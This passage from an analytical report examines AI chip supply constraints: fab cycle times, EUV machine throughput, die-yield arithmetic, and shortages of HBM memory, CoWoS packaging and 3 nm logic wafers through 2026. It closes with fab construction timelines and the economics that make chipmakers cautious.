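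While cycle time is rising, the fab finishes fewer wafers than it starts because the number in process grows. If cycle time rises from three months to six over five years, the fab starts 6 million wafers in that time and finishes 5.7 million. This 5% loss of output ends when cycle time stops rising.

A larger, lasting loss would require a change in one of the terms of the capacity formula, and cycle time is not one of them. Extra processing steps lengthen cycle time, but they reduce capacity only if they use a bottleneck machine. SEMI blames more complex processes and tighter quality control, and reports that spending on equipment per unit of wafer area has risen by more than 150% since 2020. This rise could mean that each wafer now needs more machine time, in which case capacity per machine has fallen. It could also reflect higher machine prices, or fabs buying equipment before they need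 it.

SEMI's growth rate is hard to reconcile with the Semiconductor Industry Association's figures. Doubling an average cycle time of 12 weeks gives 24 weeks by 2025, which is longer than the association's upper figure for advanced processes, even though the world's fabs still make many simpler chips. SEMI's article doesn't give the cycle times behind the growth rate, so it may be using a different measure. Longer cycle times also don't explain why fabs were buying no more blank wafers when demand for AI chips was booming, which is the question SEMI set out to answer. A fab that wants to maintain its output while cycle times lengthen has to start more wafers, so for a while it should buy more.

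Cycle time matters more when an industry has to respond to change. If wafer output is growing by 60% a year, fabs have to start about 12% more wafers than they finish when cycle time is three months, and 26% more when it is six. Output grows at the same rate either way, but fabs with the longer cycle have to commit to each increase three months earlier. Engineers who adjust a process also have to wait a full cycle to test finished chips, so they can run about four such tests in sequence each year with a three-month cycle and two with a six-month cycle. Fabs can hurry particular lots by moving them to the front of every queue, but the other lots then wait longer.

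A longer cycle time would also add to the physical delay in Yudkowsky's runaway, even if every fab kept its monthly output.

### How an EUV machine prints a layer

An EUV machine makes its light from droplets of molten tin. According to Patel, a laser hits each droplet three times. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it so strongly that it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

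Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. Each mirror loses roughly 40% of the light, according to an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys quoted in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. An EUV machine has six mirrors between the mask and the wafer, so less than 5% of the light gets through them (0.6⁶ = 0.047), before counting other losses.

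The machine prints one field at a time, a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm. The mask moves one way and the wafer the other while a narrow band of light scans across the field, and then the wafer shifts to the next field. Patel puts the acceleration of these moving parts at about nine times that of gravity. They also have to be precise enough to line up each layer with the ones below it to within about 3 nm. The machine repeats the scan dozens of times per wafer, and scanning every field once counts as one EUV pass.

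### Why actual speeds are lower than rated speeds

In the *Strategic report* section of ASML's 2025 annual report, the chief executive says the company's NXE:3800E machine processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, the NXE:3600D. Patel's working figure of 75 is about a third of 230.

One reason is the dose, the amount of light energy that each square centimeter of resist receives. ASML usually rates its machines at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²), and a higher dose takes longer to deliver. ASML specifies that an older model, the NXE:3400C, exposes at least 170 wafers an hour at 20 mJ/cm² but only 135 at 30 mJ/cm², which is 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. If exposure time is proportional to dose, each 10 mJ/cm² takes about 5.5 seconds, and the remaining 10 seconds or so per wafer go to moving and changing wafers.

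Fabs have good reason to use more light, because photons, the particles of light, arrive at random, and if too few land on a small spot, the resist there may not react properly. A contributor to SemiWiki, a chip industry website, estimated the dose needed to keep these fluctuations small. If *N* photons land on a spot on average, the number typically varies by √*N*. Keeping three times that variation within 10% of the average requires 900 photons. Over a spot 5 nm across, that is a dose of 53 mJ/cm². In a patent application cited in the same article, TSMC gives doses of 30 to 45 mJ/cm² and concedes that they are too low to prevent defects and rough edges. At 53 mJ/cm², the NXE:3400C would process about 92 wafers an hour by the arithmetic above, little more than half its higher rating.

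Machines also stop for maintenance and repairs. Patel assumes that EUV machines are available 90% of the time. The newest kind, high-NA EUV, collects light over a wider angle to print finer patterns. It was available only 84% of the time in July 2026, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*. ASML was aiming for 90% by the end of the year and 93% in the longer run.

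If inspection shows that a pattern is out of place, the fab strips off the resist and prints the layer again, which adds nothing to output. Reworking 3% of layers therefore uses about 3% of the machines' time. Even a working machine is sometimes idle, because a fab needs some slack to avoid long queues. An NXE:3400C running at 53 mJ/cm², available 90% of the time and idle for 15% of that, would average about 70 wafers an hour around the clock before any rework.

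According to ASML data in *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), the best NXE:3600D exposed just over 3,000 wafers in one day in February 2022, about 78% of what its rating of 160 an hour would allow. Only 51 machines exposed more than half a million wafers each during 2022, which takes an average of 57 an hour, day and night.

The average machine did less. Maas and colleagues' totals imply about 52 million exposures in 2022, or 39 an hour for each of the roughly 150 machines shipped by the middle of that year. Machines in regular production must have averaged more, because the 150 include new ones still awaiting installation and others used for research. Allowing six months between shipment and full use raises the average to about 47 an hour.

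Patel's assumptions give a rough planning figure of 67.5 an hour around the clock (75 × 0.9), well above the 2022 average. That rate is plausible because today's machines are faster and fabs have learned to use them better. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that TSMC doubled the number of wafers each of its machines exposed per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by adjusting the dose and the resist.

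Brighter light would let machines deliver the same dose in less time. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML has raised the power of a pre-production light source from 600 to 1,000 watts and expects machines that expose 330 wafers an hour by 2030. The ASML roadmap that Tom's Hardware reproduces is a little slower, with at least 300 an hour in 2030 or 2031 and 330 in 2032 or 2033. These are also rated speeds, and a brighter source helps less at low doses, where moving the wafers already takes much of the time.

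### How many dies work

A finished wafer has an area of about 707 cm². Rectangular dies do not fit neatly into a circle, and the number of whole ones is approximately

**dies per wafer = π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)**

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. A 300 mm wafer holds about 640 dies of 1 cm², or 64 dies of 8 cm². The larger die is close to the biggest that an EUV machine can print in one field (8.6 cm²) and about the size of the die in an Nvidia H100. Eight times the area leaves only a tenth as many dies, because large dies waste more of the edge. Real counts are slightly lower, since the fab also leaves narrow gaps for the saw.

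Defects have a much larger effect. Suppose they fall on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per square centimeter, and any one of them ruins a die. A die then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability that it has none:

***Y* = e^(−*AD*)**

With *D* at 0.1, the yield is e^(−0.1), or 90%, for the 1 cm² die and e^(−0.8), or 45%, for the 8 cm² die. The same wafers, with the same defects, give very different results:

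| Defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² die | Working dies per wafer | Yield, 8 cm² die | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 524 | 20% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 579 | 45% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 609 | 67% | 43 |

Halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 per square centimeter gives a phone-chip maker 5% more working dies and an AI chip maker 49% more. This is one reason makers of small chips are often the first customers for a new process, while it still has many defects.

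The Poisson formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster and several defects on one die ruin no more silicon than one does. A common correction is *Y* = (1 + *AD*/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 2, the yield of the 8 cm² die at 0.1 defects per cm² is 51% instead of 45%.

### Rescuing large dies

Chip designers recover many more dies by making some faults harmless. An AI accelerator consists largely of identical processing units, and it can work without a few of them. The maker tests each die, permanently switches off the faulty units and sells the die with the remaining ones working. To give every chip the same number of working units, it usually also switches off some good units on the better dies. The H100's die has 144 of these units, but the main data-center version uses 132.

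If faults are harmless in a share *r* of the die's area, and the die has enough spare units, the yield becomes approximately

***Y* = e^(−(1 − *r*)*AD*)**

because only defects in the remaining area can ruin the die. Suppose *r* is 70%. The yield of the 8 cm² die at 0.1 defects per cm² then rises from 45% to 79%, or from 29 working dies per wafer to 50. Spare units are unlikely to run out. A die has only 0.56 defects in its repairable area on average, and fewer than one die in 50 has three or more. Twelve spares are far more than such random defects require, though they also let the maker drop units that work but are slow or draw too much power.

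The spares take up silicon that does no computing. With 132 of 144 units in use, the 50 dies do about as much work as 46 complete ones, nearly 60% more than the 29 the fab could have sold without this method. In practice the gain is smaller, because some faults, such as a short circuit in the power supply, can disable a whole die wherever they occur.

A maker that rescues dies this way gains less from cleaner manufacturing. Halving the defect density would raise the number of usable dies by 13%, compared with 49% without rescue. Even eliminating all defects would only raise the number from 50 to 64 per wafer, a one-time gain of 28%.

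## Which part of an AI chip is in shortest supply?

Every accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging, so the number of chips the industry can finish is the smallest of three numbers:

**chips = smallest of (logic wafers × chips per logic wafer), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (CoWoS wafers × packages per CoWoS wafer)**

A CoWoS wafer is the unit of packaging capacity. TSMC forms interposers on a 300 mm wafer, mounts logic dies and memory stacks on the interposers, and then cuts the wafer into separate packages.

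Packaging was in shortest supply in 2023, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was by late 2025. In 2026, 3 nm logic wafers also ran short, and by that autumn buyers could not get enough of any of the three.

Suppose a company can get 20,000 logic wafers, 30,000 CoWoS wafers and 80 million gigabytes of HBM in a month. Its chip has two large logic dies. At 50 usable dies per wafer, it has enough logic for 500,000 chips. At 15 packages per CoWoS wafer, it can package 450,000. With 192 GB of HBM per chip, the amount in Nvidia's B200, it has enough memory for about 417,000. Memory therefore limits its output, and extra logic wafers would only leave it with unused dies. If it switches to a chip with 288 GB, as Nvidia did with the B300, the same monthly supply of memory is enough for only about 278,000 chips.

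When a package fails, the maker has to throw away the dies and memory inside, so the failure wastes all three inputs. If 5% of packages fail, output falls by 5% whichever input is scarcest.

### Packaging first, then memory

In *AI Capacity Constraints*, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) considered TSMC's CoWoS packaging the main bottleneck, though high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was also scarce. AI chips already accounted for most of the demand for both, so Nvidia could take over little capacity from other customers. Logic dies were easy to get because weak phone and PC sales had left TSMC's 5 nm lines running at less than 70% of capacity. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia ordering H100 wafers long before TSMC could package them, with TSMC storing the nearly finished wafers in the meantime.

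For 2024 and 2025 there are estimates of how much of each input AI chip makers used. Epoch AI starts with the number of chips of each model that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold, and adds an allowance for chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then converts chips into components:

**logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

**CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)**

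**HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield**

Die size determines how many chips a logic wafer can supply, and the combined area of the dies and memory stacks determines how many packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. Because chip makers use these components before they sell the chip, Epoch AI dates demand for memory and packaging about eight weeks before the sale, and demand for logic earlier still.

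Finally, Epoch AI divides by total supply. It estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up the result because TSMC makes about 90% of such wafers. For HBM, it uses Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates.

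Most of these numbers are uncertain, so each gets a range instead of a single value. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly picks a random value from every range and calculates the shares. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a version that does this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives a 90% interval.

Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The newer estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology* are slightly lower, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of logic. They also give shares by quarter:

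| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. Memory became scarcer mainly because each new chip used more of it. US export controls delayed the memory shortage a little. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the controls took effect at the end of 2024 and then bought far less, which left more for American designers without requiring new factories. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all of that extra supply too.

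A high share does not prove a shortage, because AI companies could buy nearly all the HBM sold while memory makers still had plenty left. The fact that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year is stronger evidence. The share is a better guide to how much more AI companies could get by outbidding other buyers. They had almost no one left to outbid for HBM, while nearly 90% of advanced logic still went into other products.

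AI chip designers could easily afford to bid for that logic. It made up 13% of their component costs in 2025, compared with 60% for HBM. Paying twice as much for every logic wafer would have raised those costs by only about 13%.

### How firm are these shares?

Companies seldom publish their unit sales, yields or the number of packages they get from a CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI has to estimate all three, and a mistake in any of them directly affects the shares.

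Inventory is another weak point. Nvidia reports the value of its inventory but not which components it contains, and Epoch AI assigns much of the year-end inventory to the last quarter of 2025. This makes the 97% figure for HBM less reliable than the full-year figure. Even for the full year, about 5% of the simulations have the four designers using more HBM than the world produced, which almost never happens for CoWoS.

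The low share for logic is the most reliable of the three results. Epoch AI's counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, but a correction of that size would change a 12% share by less than two percentage points.

The CoWoS average hides a shortage of CoWoS-L. In mid-2025, CoWoS-L stayed scarce while unsold stocks of products that use the older CoWoS-S built up. CoWoS-L joins dies with small silicon bridges to allow larger packages, and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, depends on it.

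### Why HBM uses so much silicon

HBM is DRAM, the kind of memory that phones and PCs use, stacked 8 or 12 dies high. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias connect the dies to each other and to a base die that controls them. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin chips, needs nearly four times as much.

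The vias and the circuits for a very wide connection take up part of the extra area. Stacking also lowers yield. If a maker adds each of 12 layers successfully 98% of the time, only 78% of its stacks work, and a failed stack can waste many good dies. Customers' speed requirements rule out still more stacks. Nvidia wants each data line of an HBM4 stack to carry about 11 billion bits per second, which memory makers find hard to achieve with acceptable yields. If a bit takes twice the area to begin with and a third of the memory then fails, each usable bit takes three times the area.

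In return for this area, buyers get bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits per second, for a total of about 2.6 terabytes per second. The stack takes up about 13 mm of the processor's edge. Patel estimates that ordinary memory connected along the same stretch would have 64 or 128 lines and deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, which is 20 to 40 times less.

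An accelerator with ordinary DRAM would therefore get several times as many bits from each memory wafer, but its logic dies would spend most of their time waiting for data. That could still make sense for work that isn't urgent. Patel doubts there is much demand for slower answers, since AI companies could already sell them at a much lower price with their existing chips, and they don't.

### How much capacity can phones and PCs still give up?

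In the same interview, from March 2026, Patel claimed that AI had grown by taking over fab capacity from the phone and PC industries, but that taking more was now close to impossible. He said Nvidia was now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

This is compatible with a 12% share of advanced logic because the two claims concern different years and different wafers. Epoch AI's figure is the share of all 3 nm and 5 nm production that went to four designers' accelerators in 2025. Most accelerators still used 5 nm processes that year, and Apple probably bought more 3 nm wafers than the four designers together. In 2026 the main accelerator families all began moving to 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues, writing for Patel's firm, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

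Their estimate also includes the processors and networking chips in AI servers, so some of the difference comes from definitions, but most of it looks real. If TSMC makes about 2 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, AI's share would be nearly 1.2 million. That is about three times as many as the four designers used in 2025 at 3 nm and 5 nm combined, and Nvidia is still making large numbers of Blackwell chips on the older process.

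Taken literally, Patel's claim is still too strong. In an analysis from the day before the interview appeared, Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to use 437,000 3 nm wafers in 2026. They calculated that moving 5% of these to AI would allow about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs, and moving 25% would allow about 700,000.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers. Shifting 25% of phone wafers to AI chips would therefore supply about 2 gigawatts, and shifting all of them would supply about 8. That is a useful reserve when US data centers are adding roughly 20 gigawatts in a year, but the industry can only use it once. Each gigawatt also takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers, so extra logic chips would do little good without more memory.

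Memory has the most capacity that could still be shifted from consumer devices to AI chips. Consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, according to Patel. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free 7% of the world's DRAM, or nearly 80% as many bits as all the HBM that buyers want in 2026. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the freed wafers would make only 20% to 27% of that HBM.

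Their main forecast was a milder fall of 10% to 15%, which they thought memory makers had already planned for. Patel forecast a much larger fall in phone sales, from about 1.1 billion phones a year to perhaps 800 million in 2026. Even then, the memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than sales, because most of the lost sales would be of cheap phones, which have less memory than expensive ones.

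Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than they used to. Patel estimates that the price of ordinary DRAM had roughly tripled by March 2026, which adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone with 12 GB. Ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues therefore expect that AI companies will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to get memory makers to convert more production lines.

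More recent reports suggest that logic capacity can still move between customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that Amazon had obtained more 3 nm capacity for its AI chips. But Nvidia and Apple still had the largest claims on TSMC's advanced production, so AI demand had not pushed out Apple, the biggest phone maker. TSMC does not publish how many wafers each customer gets, so it is hard to tell how much more capacity could move from phone makers to AI chips.

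### Logic and packaging in late 2026

Early in 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors he had asked cloud companies whether a lack of electricity was holding them back. They replied that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", as quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that by the second quarter TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month and still could not meet demand. Its newer 2 nm process might reach 140,000 wafers a month within a year of its introduction. At first, however, 2 nm mainly helps AI because phone chips can move to it, leaving more 3 nm capacity for AI chips.

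TSMC has also been getting more output from its existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3 nm lines to run at over 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC sends wafers to other fabs for some layers. To increase output further, TSMC needs new cleanrooms.

Packaging has turned out to be scarcer than expected. In March the shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, seemed to be easing, since TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match its limited supply of 3 nm wafers and had no reason to build more. By July TSMC's C.C. Wei was calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", as Wang reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). One likely reason is that makers of server processors had begun to want the same kind of packaging, and lines planned around the supply of AI dies had little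 room for them.

Estimates of CoWoS capacity range from 90,000 to 130,000 wafers a month or a little more for 2026, and from 200,000 to 227,000 for 2027. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. The research firm TrendForce gives figures of over 106,000 in 2026 and 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The newspaper China Times expects more than 130,000 and then 200,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, also gives 200,000 as a minimum for 2027.

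Even that expansion may fall short of demand. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts demand for TSMC's CoWoS at 2.165 million wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month, according to *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. If the capacity estimates are for the end of each year and growth is steady, TSMC's capacity will average between 145,000 and 179,000 wafers a month over 2027.

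Other companies can take some of the overflow. DIGITIMES expects demand for similar packaging that the contractors ASE and Amkor provide to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure, mostly for server processors. Amazon and Google also plan to use Intel's alternative to CoWoS for some of their chips.

Testing has become slower as packages have grown more complex. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as one from the H100's generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. With the same test equipment, a company that switched entirely to Blackwell could test only a quarter to a third as many chips. But a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, so testing time per unit of computing power rises by only 20% to 60%.

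### Which shortage is worst?

Price increases alone don't show which part is scarcest, because memory makers and TSMC set prices differently. DRAM prices have tripled, while TSMC is reportedly considering increases of only 10% to 20% for CoWoS and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027. Memory makers let prices rise until demand falls to match supply. TSMC keeps its prices fairly steady and decides how much each customer gets, so it can have a severe shortage even when its prices rise only modestly. The increase for CoWoS would also do little to discourage buyers, because CoWoS made up 16% of the component cost of AI chips in 2025, and a 20% increase would add only about 3% to that cost.

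In June, Wei spoke of restrictions "everywhere" rather than singling out one component. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that he listed logic, memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power as things AI needs. Wei expected PC makers to cope by using less memory. The shortage has already made phones and laptops more expensive by raising memory costs, according to Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs*.

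The HBM shortage is the least likely to ease soon. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected it to last through 2027. All three suppliers were effectively sold out, and large customers were reportedly offering to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra will add to demand, since it has about four times as much HBM per package as its predecessor, Rubin. Packaging should be easier to expand than the supply of HBM or logic dies, because it is much simpler than making either kind of die. Large increases in logic or memory die production have to wait for new fabs.

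## How long does it take to add chipmaking capacity?

According to SemiWiki, TSMC's C. C. Wei told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, and that there are "no shortcuts". By that estimate, a company that commits to a fab today will get its first wafers in two to three years and full output in three to five. If demand for AI computing keeps multiplying by 2.5 each year, it will be almost 16 times today's level in three years.

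### From site to full output

A chipmaker first needs a site with enough land, water and electricity, and permission to build there. If it already runs fabs on the site, it has done much of this work. In early 2026, though, TSMC was still applying for a permit for its fourth fab in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

Contractors then put up the building and the cleanroom inside it. Patel says fans have to replace all of a cleanroom's air every three seconds to keep the number of particles near the wafers very low. He thinks Elon Musk, who wants to build a very large fab called Terafab, could finish a cleanroom in a year or two.

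Installing the machines comes next. ASML assembles each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, and flies it to the customer on several planes. Engineers there reassemble and retest it, and the whole process takes many months. The other machines also need supplies of gas, chemicals and power. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the building was complete and crews were installing machines by October 2026, with production due in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account and transcript of TSMC's earnings call that month.

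That period has to include qualification, in which engineers run test wafers and adjust the machines until the chips meet their specifications. Each complete test run takes about three months. A fab that copies a process from an operating fab needs fewer test runs than one that introduces a new process.

During the ramp, the owner adds machines in batches, trains staff and tracks down the causes of defects. These are rough durations for the whole sequence:

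| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Site and permits | Varies widely, short on an existing site |
| Building and cleanroom | 1 to 2 years |
| Installing machines and qualification | About 1 year |
| Ramp to full output | 1 to 2 years |

The ramp considerably reduces a fab's early output. At full capacity, a fab designed for 30,000 3 nm wafers a month could supply the main logic dies for 6.5 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips a year, using Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. If output climbs steadily from zero over 18 months, the fab makes 270,000 fewer wafers in that time than it would at full capacity, enough for about 5 gigawatts.

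### Taiwan, Arizona and data centers

TSMC took a little over two years to bring its first 5 nm fab, in Tainan, from groundbreaking in January 2018 to volume production by the second quarter of 2020. Its first Arizona fab took about three and a half years, from the spring of 2021 to the last quarter of 2024, even though it used a version of the same process that was by then well understood. In 2023 TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the machines.

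Recent projects in Taiwan look faster still. *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (techsoda, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Wei announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan that would start production in the first half of 2027, roughly a year later. In October he announced another, due in the first half of 2028, roughly a year and a half later. These intervals may understate the full construction time, because a company can prepare a site and start building well before it announces what the fab will make, so they are consistent with his figure of two to three years. But they suggest that extending an existing group of fabs is much quicker than starting a new group.

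Building abroad also costs more. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in the next few years, according to 张.

A data center is a much simpler building than a fab. Patel says one takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built some in eight months. The largest take longer (about two years for a gigawatt-scale site, according to Epoch AI), but even those can be ready before a fab started at the same time. Cloud companies can therefore raise their demand for chips faster than chipmakers can add capacity.

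### TSMC's expansion in 2026

By September 2026 TSMC was building thirteen plants in Taiwan and six in the United States, Japan and Germany, according to Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site. The total is a poor guide to how many more AI chips TSMC will be able to make, because it includes packaging plants and a German fab that will make older kinds of chip for cars and industry.

Besides constructing new buildings, TSMC is expanding by converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm production and moving work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. It expects its yearly capacity for the 2 nm family of processes to more than double in 2027.

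In January 2026, TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year, up from roughly $41 billion in 2025. In April it pointed to the top of that range, and in July it raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion. Its estimate of the equipment it needed grew much faster. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said the estimate was 1.5 times TSMC's late-2025 projection by the end of March and 1.9 times by July (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*, 2026).

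Equipment needs rose by 90% but the midpoint of TSMC's budget rose by only 15%, most likely because the company will receive and pay for many of those machines after 2026. Analysts expect it to spend more in 2027. Their average forecast is $75 billion, and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion.

TSMC may also be having trouble spending the money. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach its spending range, it would need to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. In October it kept the range unchanged and said that equipment was in short supply. It tries to limit the effect of the shortage by planning with toolmakers well in advance.

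Xataka reports that Hou said TSMC's main difficulty in both Taiwan and the United States was finding enough skilled construction workers. He also said that all nineteen plants together would not meet demand. The worker shortage fits Patel's view that cleanroom space is the tightest limit on fabs in 2026 and 2027, since building cleanrooms requires these workers. Few people have experience of the work, so each new project has to compete for them unless robots can do it.

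The competition is worldwide. SEMI expects companies to start building 20 new 300 mm fabs or production lines in 2026 and 18 in 2027, according to the Dutch trade publication Link Magazine. It also expects 13 to open in 2026 and 23 in 2027, so some relief is coming, though each will still have to ramp up production.

### Capacity and demand

SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts that total world capacity for 300 mm wafers will grow by 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. Most of that capacity makes memory and older kinds of chip. In June 2025, SEMI forecast that capacity for advanced logic chips (7 nm and below) would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.16 million in 2026 and 1.4 million in 2028 (SEMI 2025). The table compares these rates with measures of demand for AI chips.

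| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All 300 mm capacity, 2027 to 2029 | 8% |
| Capacity at 7 nm and below, 2024 to 2028 | about 14% |
| Capacity at 2 nm and below, 2025 to 2028 | at least 36% |
| Demand for CoWoS packaging | about 80% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | about 150% |

The CoWoS figure is Wei's, as reported by t.media. The last row is Epoch AI's estimate of a growth factor of 2.5.

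Computing power can grow 150% a year for a while even if wafer output grows only 14%. If chips keep improving at their long-run pace, the industry needs about 1.6 times as many each year. If the number of chips per wafer stays the same, AI's share of advanced wafers must grow by about 40% a year (1.6 ÷ 1.14 = 1.4). Starting from the 12% of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, the share would reach 100% in a little over six years. Starting from the 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output that Chiam and colleagues estimated for 2026, it would take 18 months. The actual limit probably lies between these, because designers can move to 2 nm, but phones and server processors also need advanced wafers.

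SEMI's forecast for advanced capacity is probably too low by now. In October 2025, SEMI (2025) expected chipmakers to spend $116 billion on equipment for 300 mm fabs in 2026. In April, SEMI (2026) raised this to $133 billion, and its third-quarter forecast was $149 billion. The implied figure for 2028 has risen 40%, from $138 billion to about $194 billion. If chipmakers also add 40% more advanced capacity between 2026 and 2028 than SEMI forecast, capacity will grow about 14% a year instead of 10%. Even tripling the forecast additions would bring growth to only 27% a year.

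Spending on equipment is rising by 31% in 2026, while total capacity is growing by only 7%. The rates differ because equipment spending pays for additions to capacity, which are small compared with what already exists. If additions equal 7% of capacity one year and are 31% larger the next, capacity grows by less than 9% in the second year.

Much of the money also goes into upgrading existing lines. Memory makers will spend 29% more on equipment in 2026, according to SEMI's June forecast (SEMI, 2026), but their capacity will rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. They are switching to processes that store more bits on each wafer and to products such as HBM that take more steps to make. Wafer counts therefore understate the growth in bits produced, although HBM partly offsets this because it uses more wafer area per bit.

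### Why chipmakers are cautious

Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the claim that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Actual costs have risen more slowly. A leading fab cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and TSMC's original plan for three fabs in Arizona came to $65 billion, or nearly $22 billion each. That is a doubling about every seven years. At the rate Rock's law predicts, each fab would have cost around $180 billion. Part of the rise is because fabs have gotten bigger, so the cost per wafer has gone up less.

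Most of this cost is the same whether or not anyone buys the chips. Spread over five years, $20 billion is $4 billion a year. For a fab that can make 30,000 wafers a month, that is about $11,000 per wafer at full capacity and $22,000 at half capacity.

A simple rule shows how much a cautious owner should build. Let *c* be the yearly cost of one more unit of capacity, *m* the amount it earns above running costs if customers use it, and *p* the probability that they will. Building it pays on average if

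***p* > *c*/*m***

A chip designer can want more capacity than a fab owner should build at its own risk, even when both have the same demand forecast. Suppose extra capacity costs the fab owner $1 and earns $2 when in use. The owner should build it only if the chance of filling it is above 50%. If the designer pays $1 for components and sells the finished chip for $4, it should order more as long as the chance of a sale is above 25%.

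Patel thinks disbelief is the main reason. In his account, AI companies know roughly how much computing they need, Nvidia prepares for a little less, and its suppliers prepare for even less, in some cases only half. Small doubts add up along a supply chain. If four companies in a row each prepare for 90% of what their customer expects, the last prepares for about 66% of the original amount.

Chipmakers have overestimated demand often enough to make doubt reasonable. SEMI (2023) reported in March 2023 that expansion was slowing after strong growth in 2021 and 2022, because demand for memory and logic was weak. That year, memory makers lost money and TSMC had spare 5 nm capacity. Long construction times make gluts more likely. High prices lead several companies to start fabs at about the same time, and the fabs open together two or three years later, when demand may have changed.

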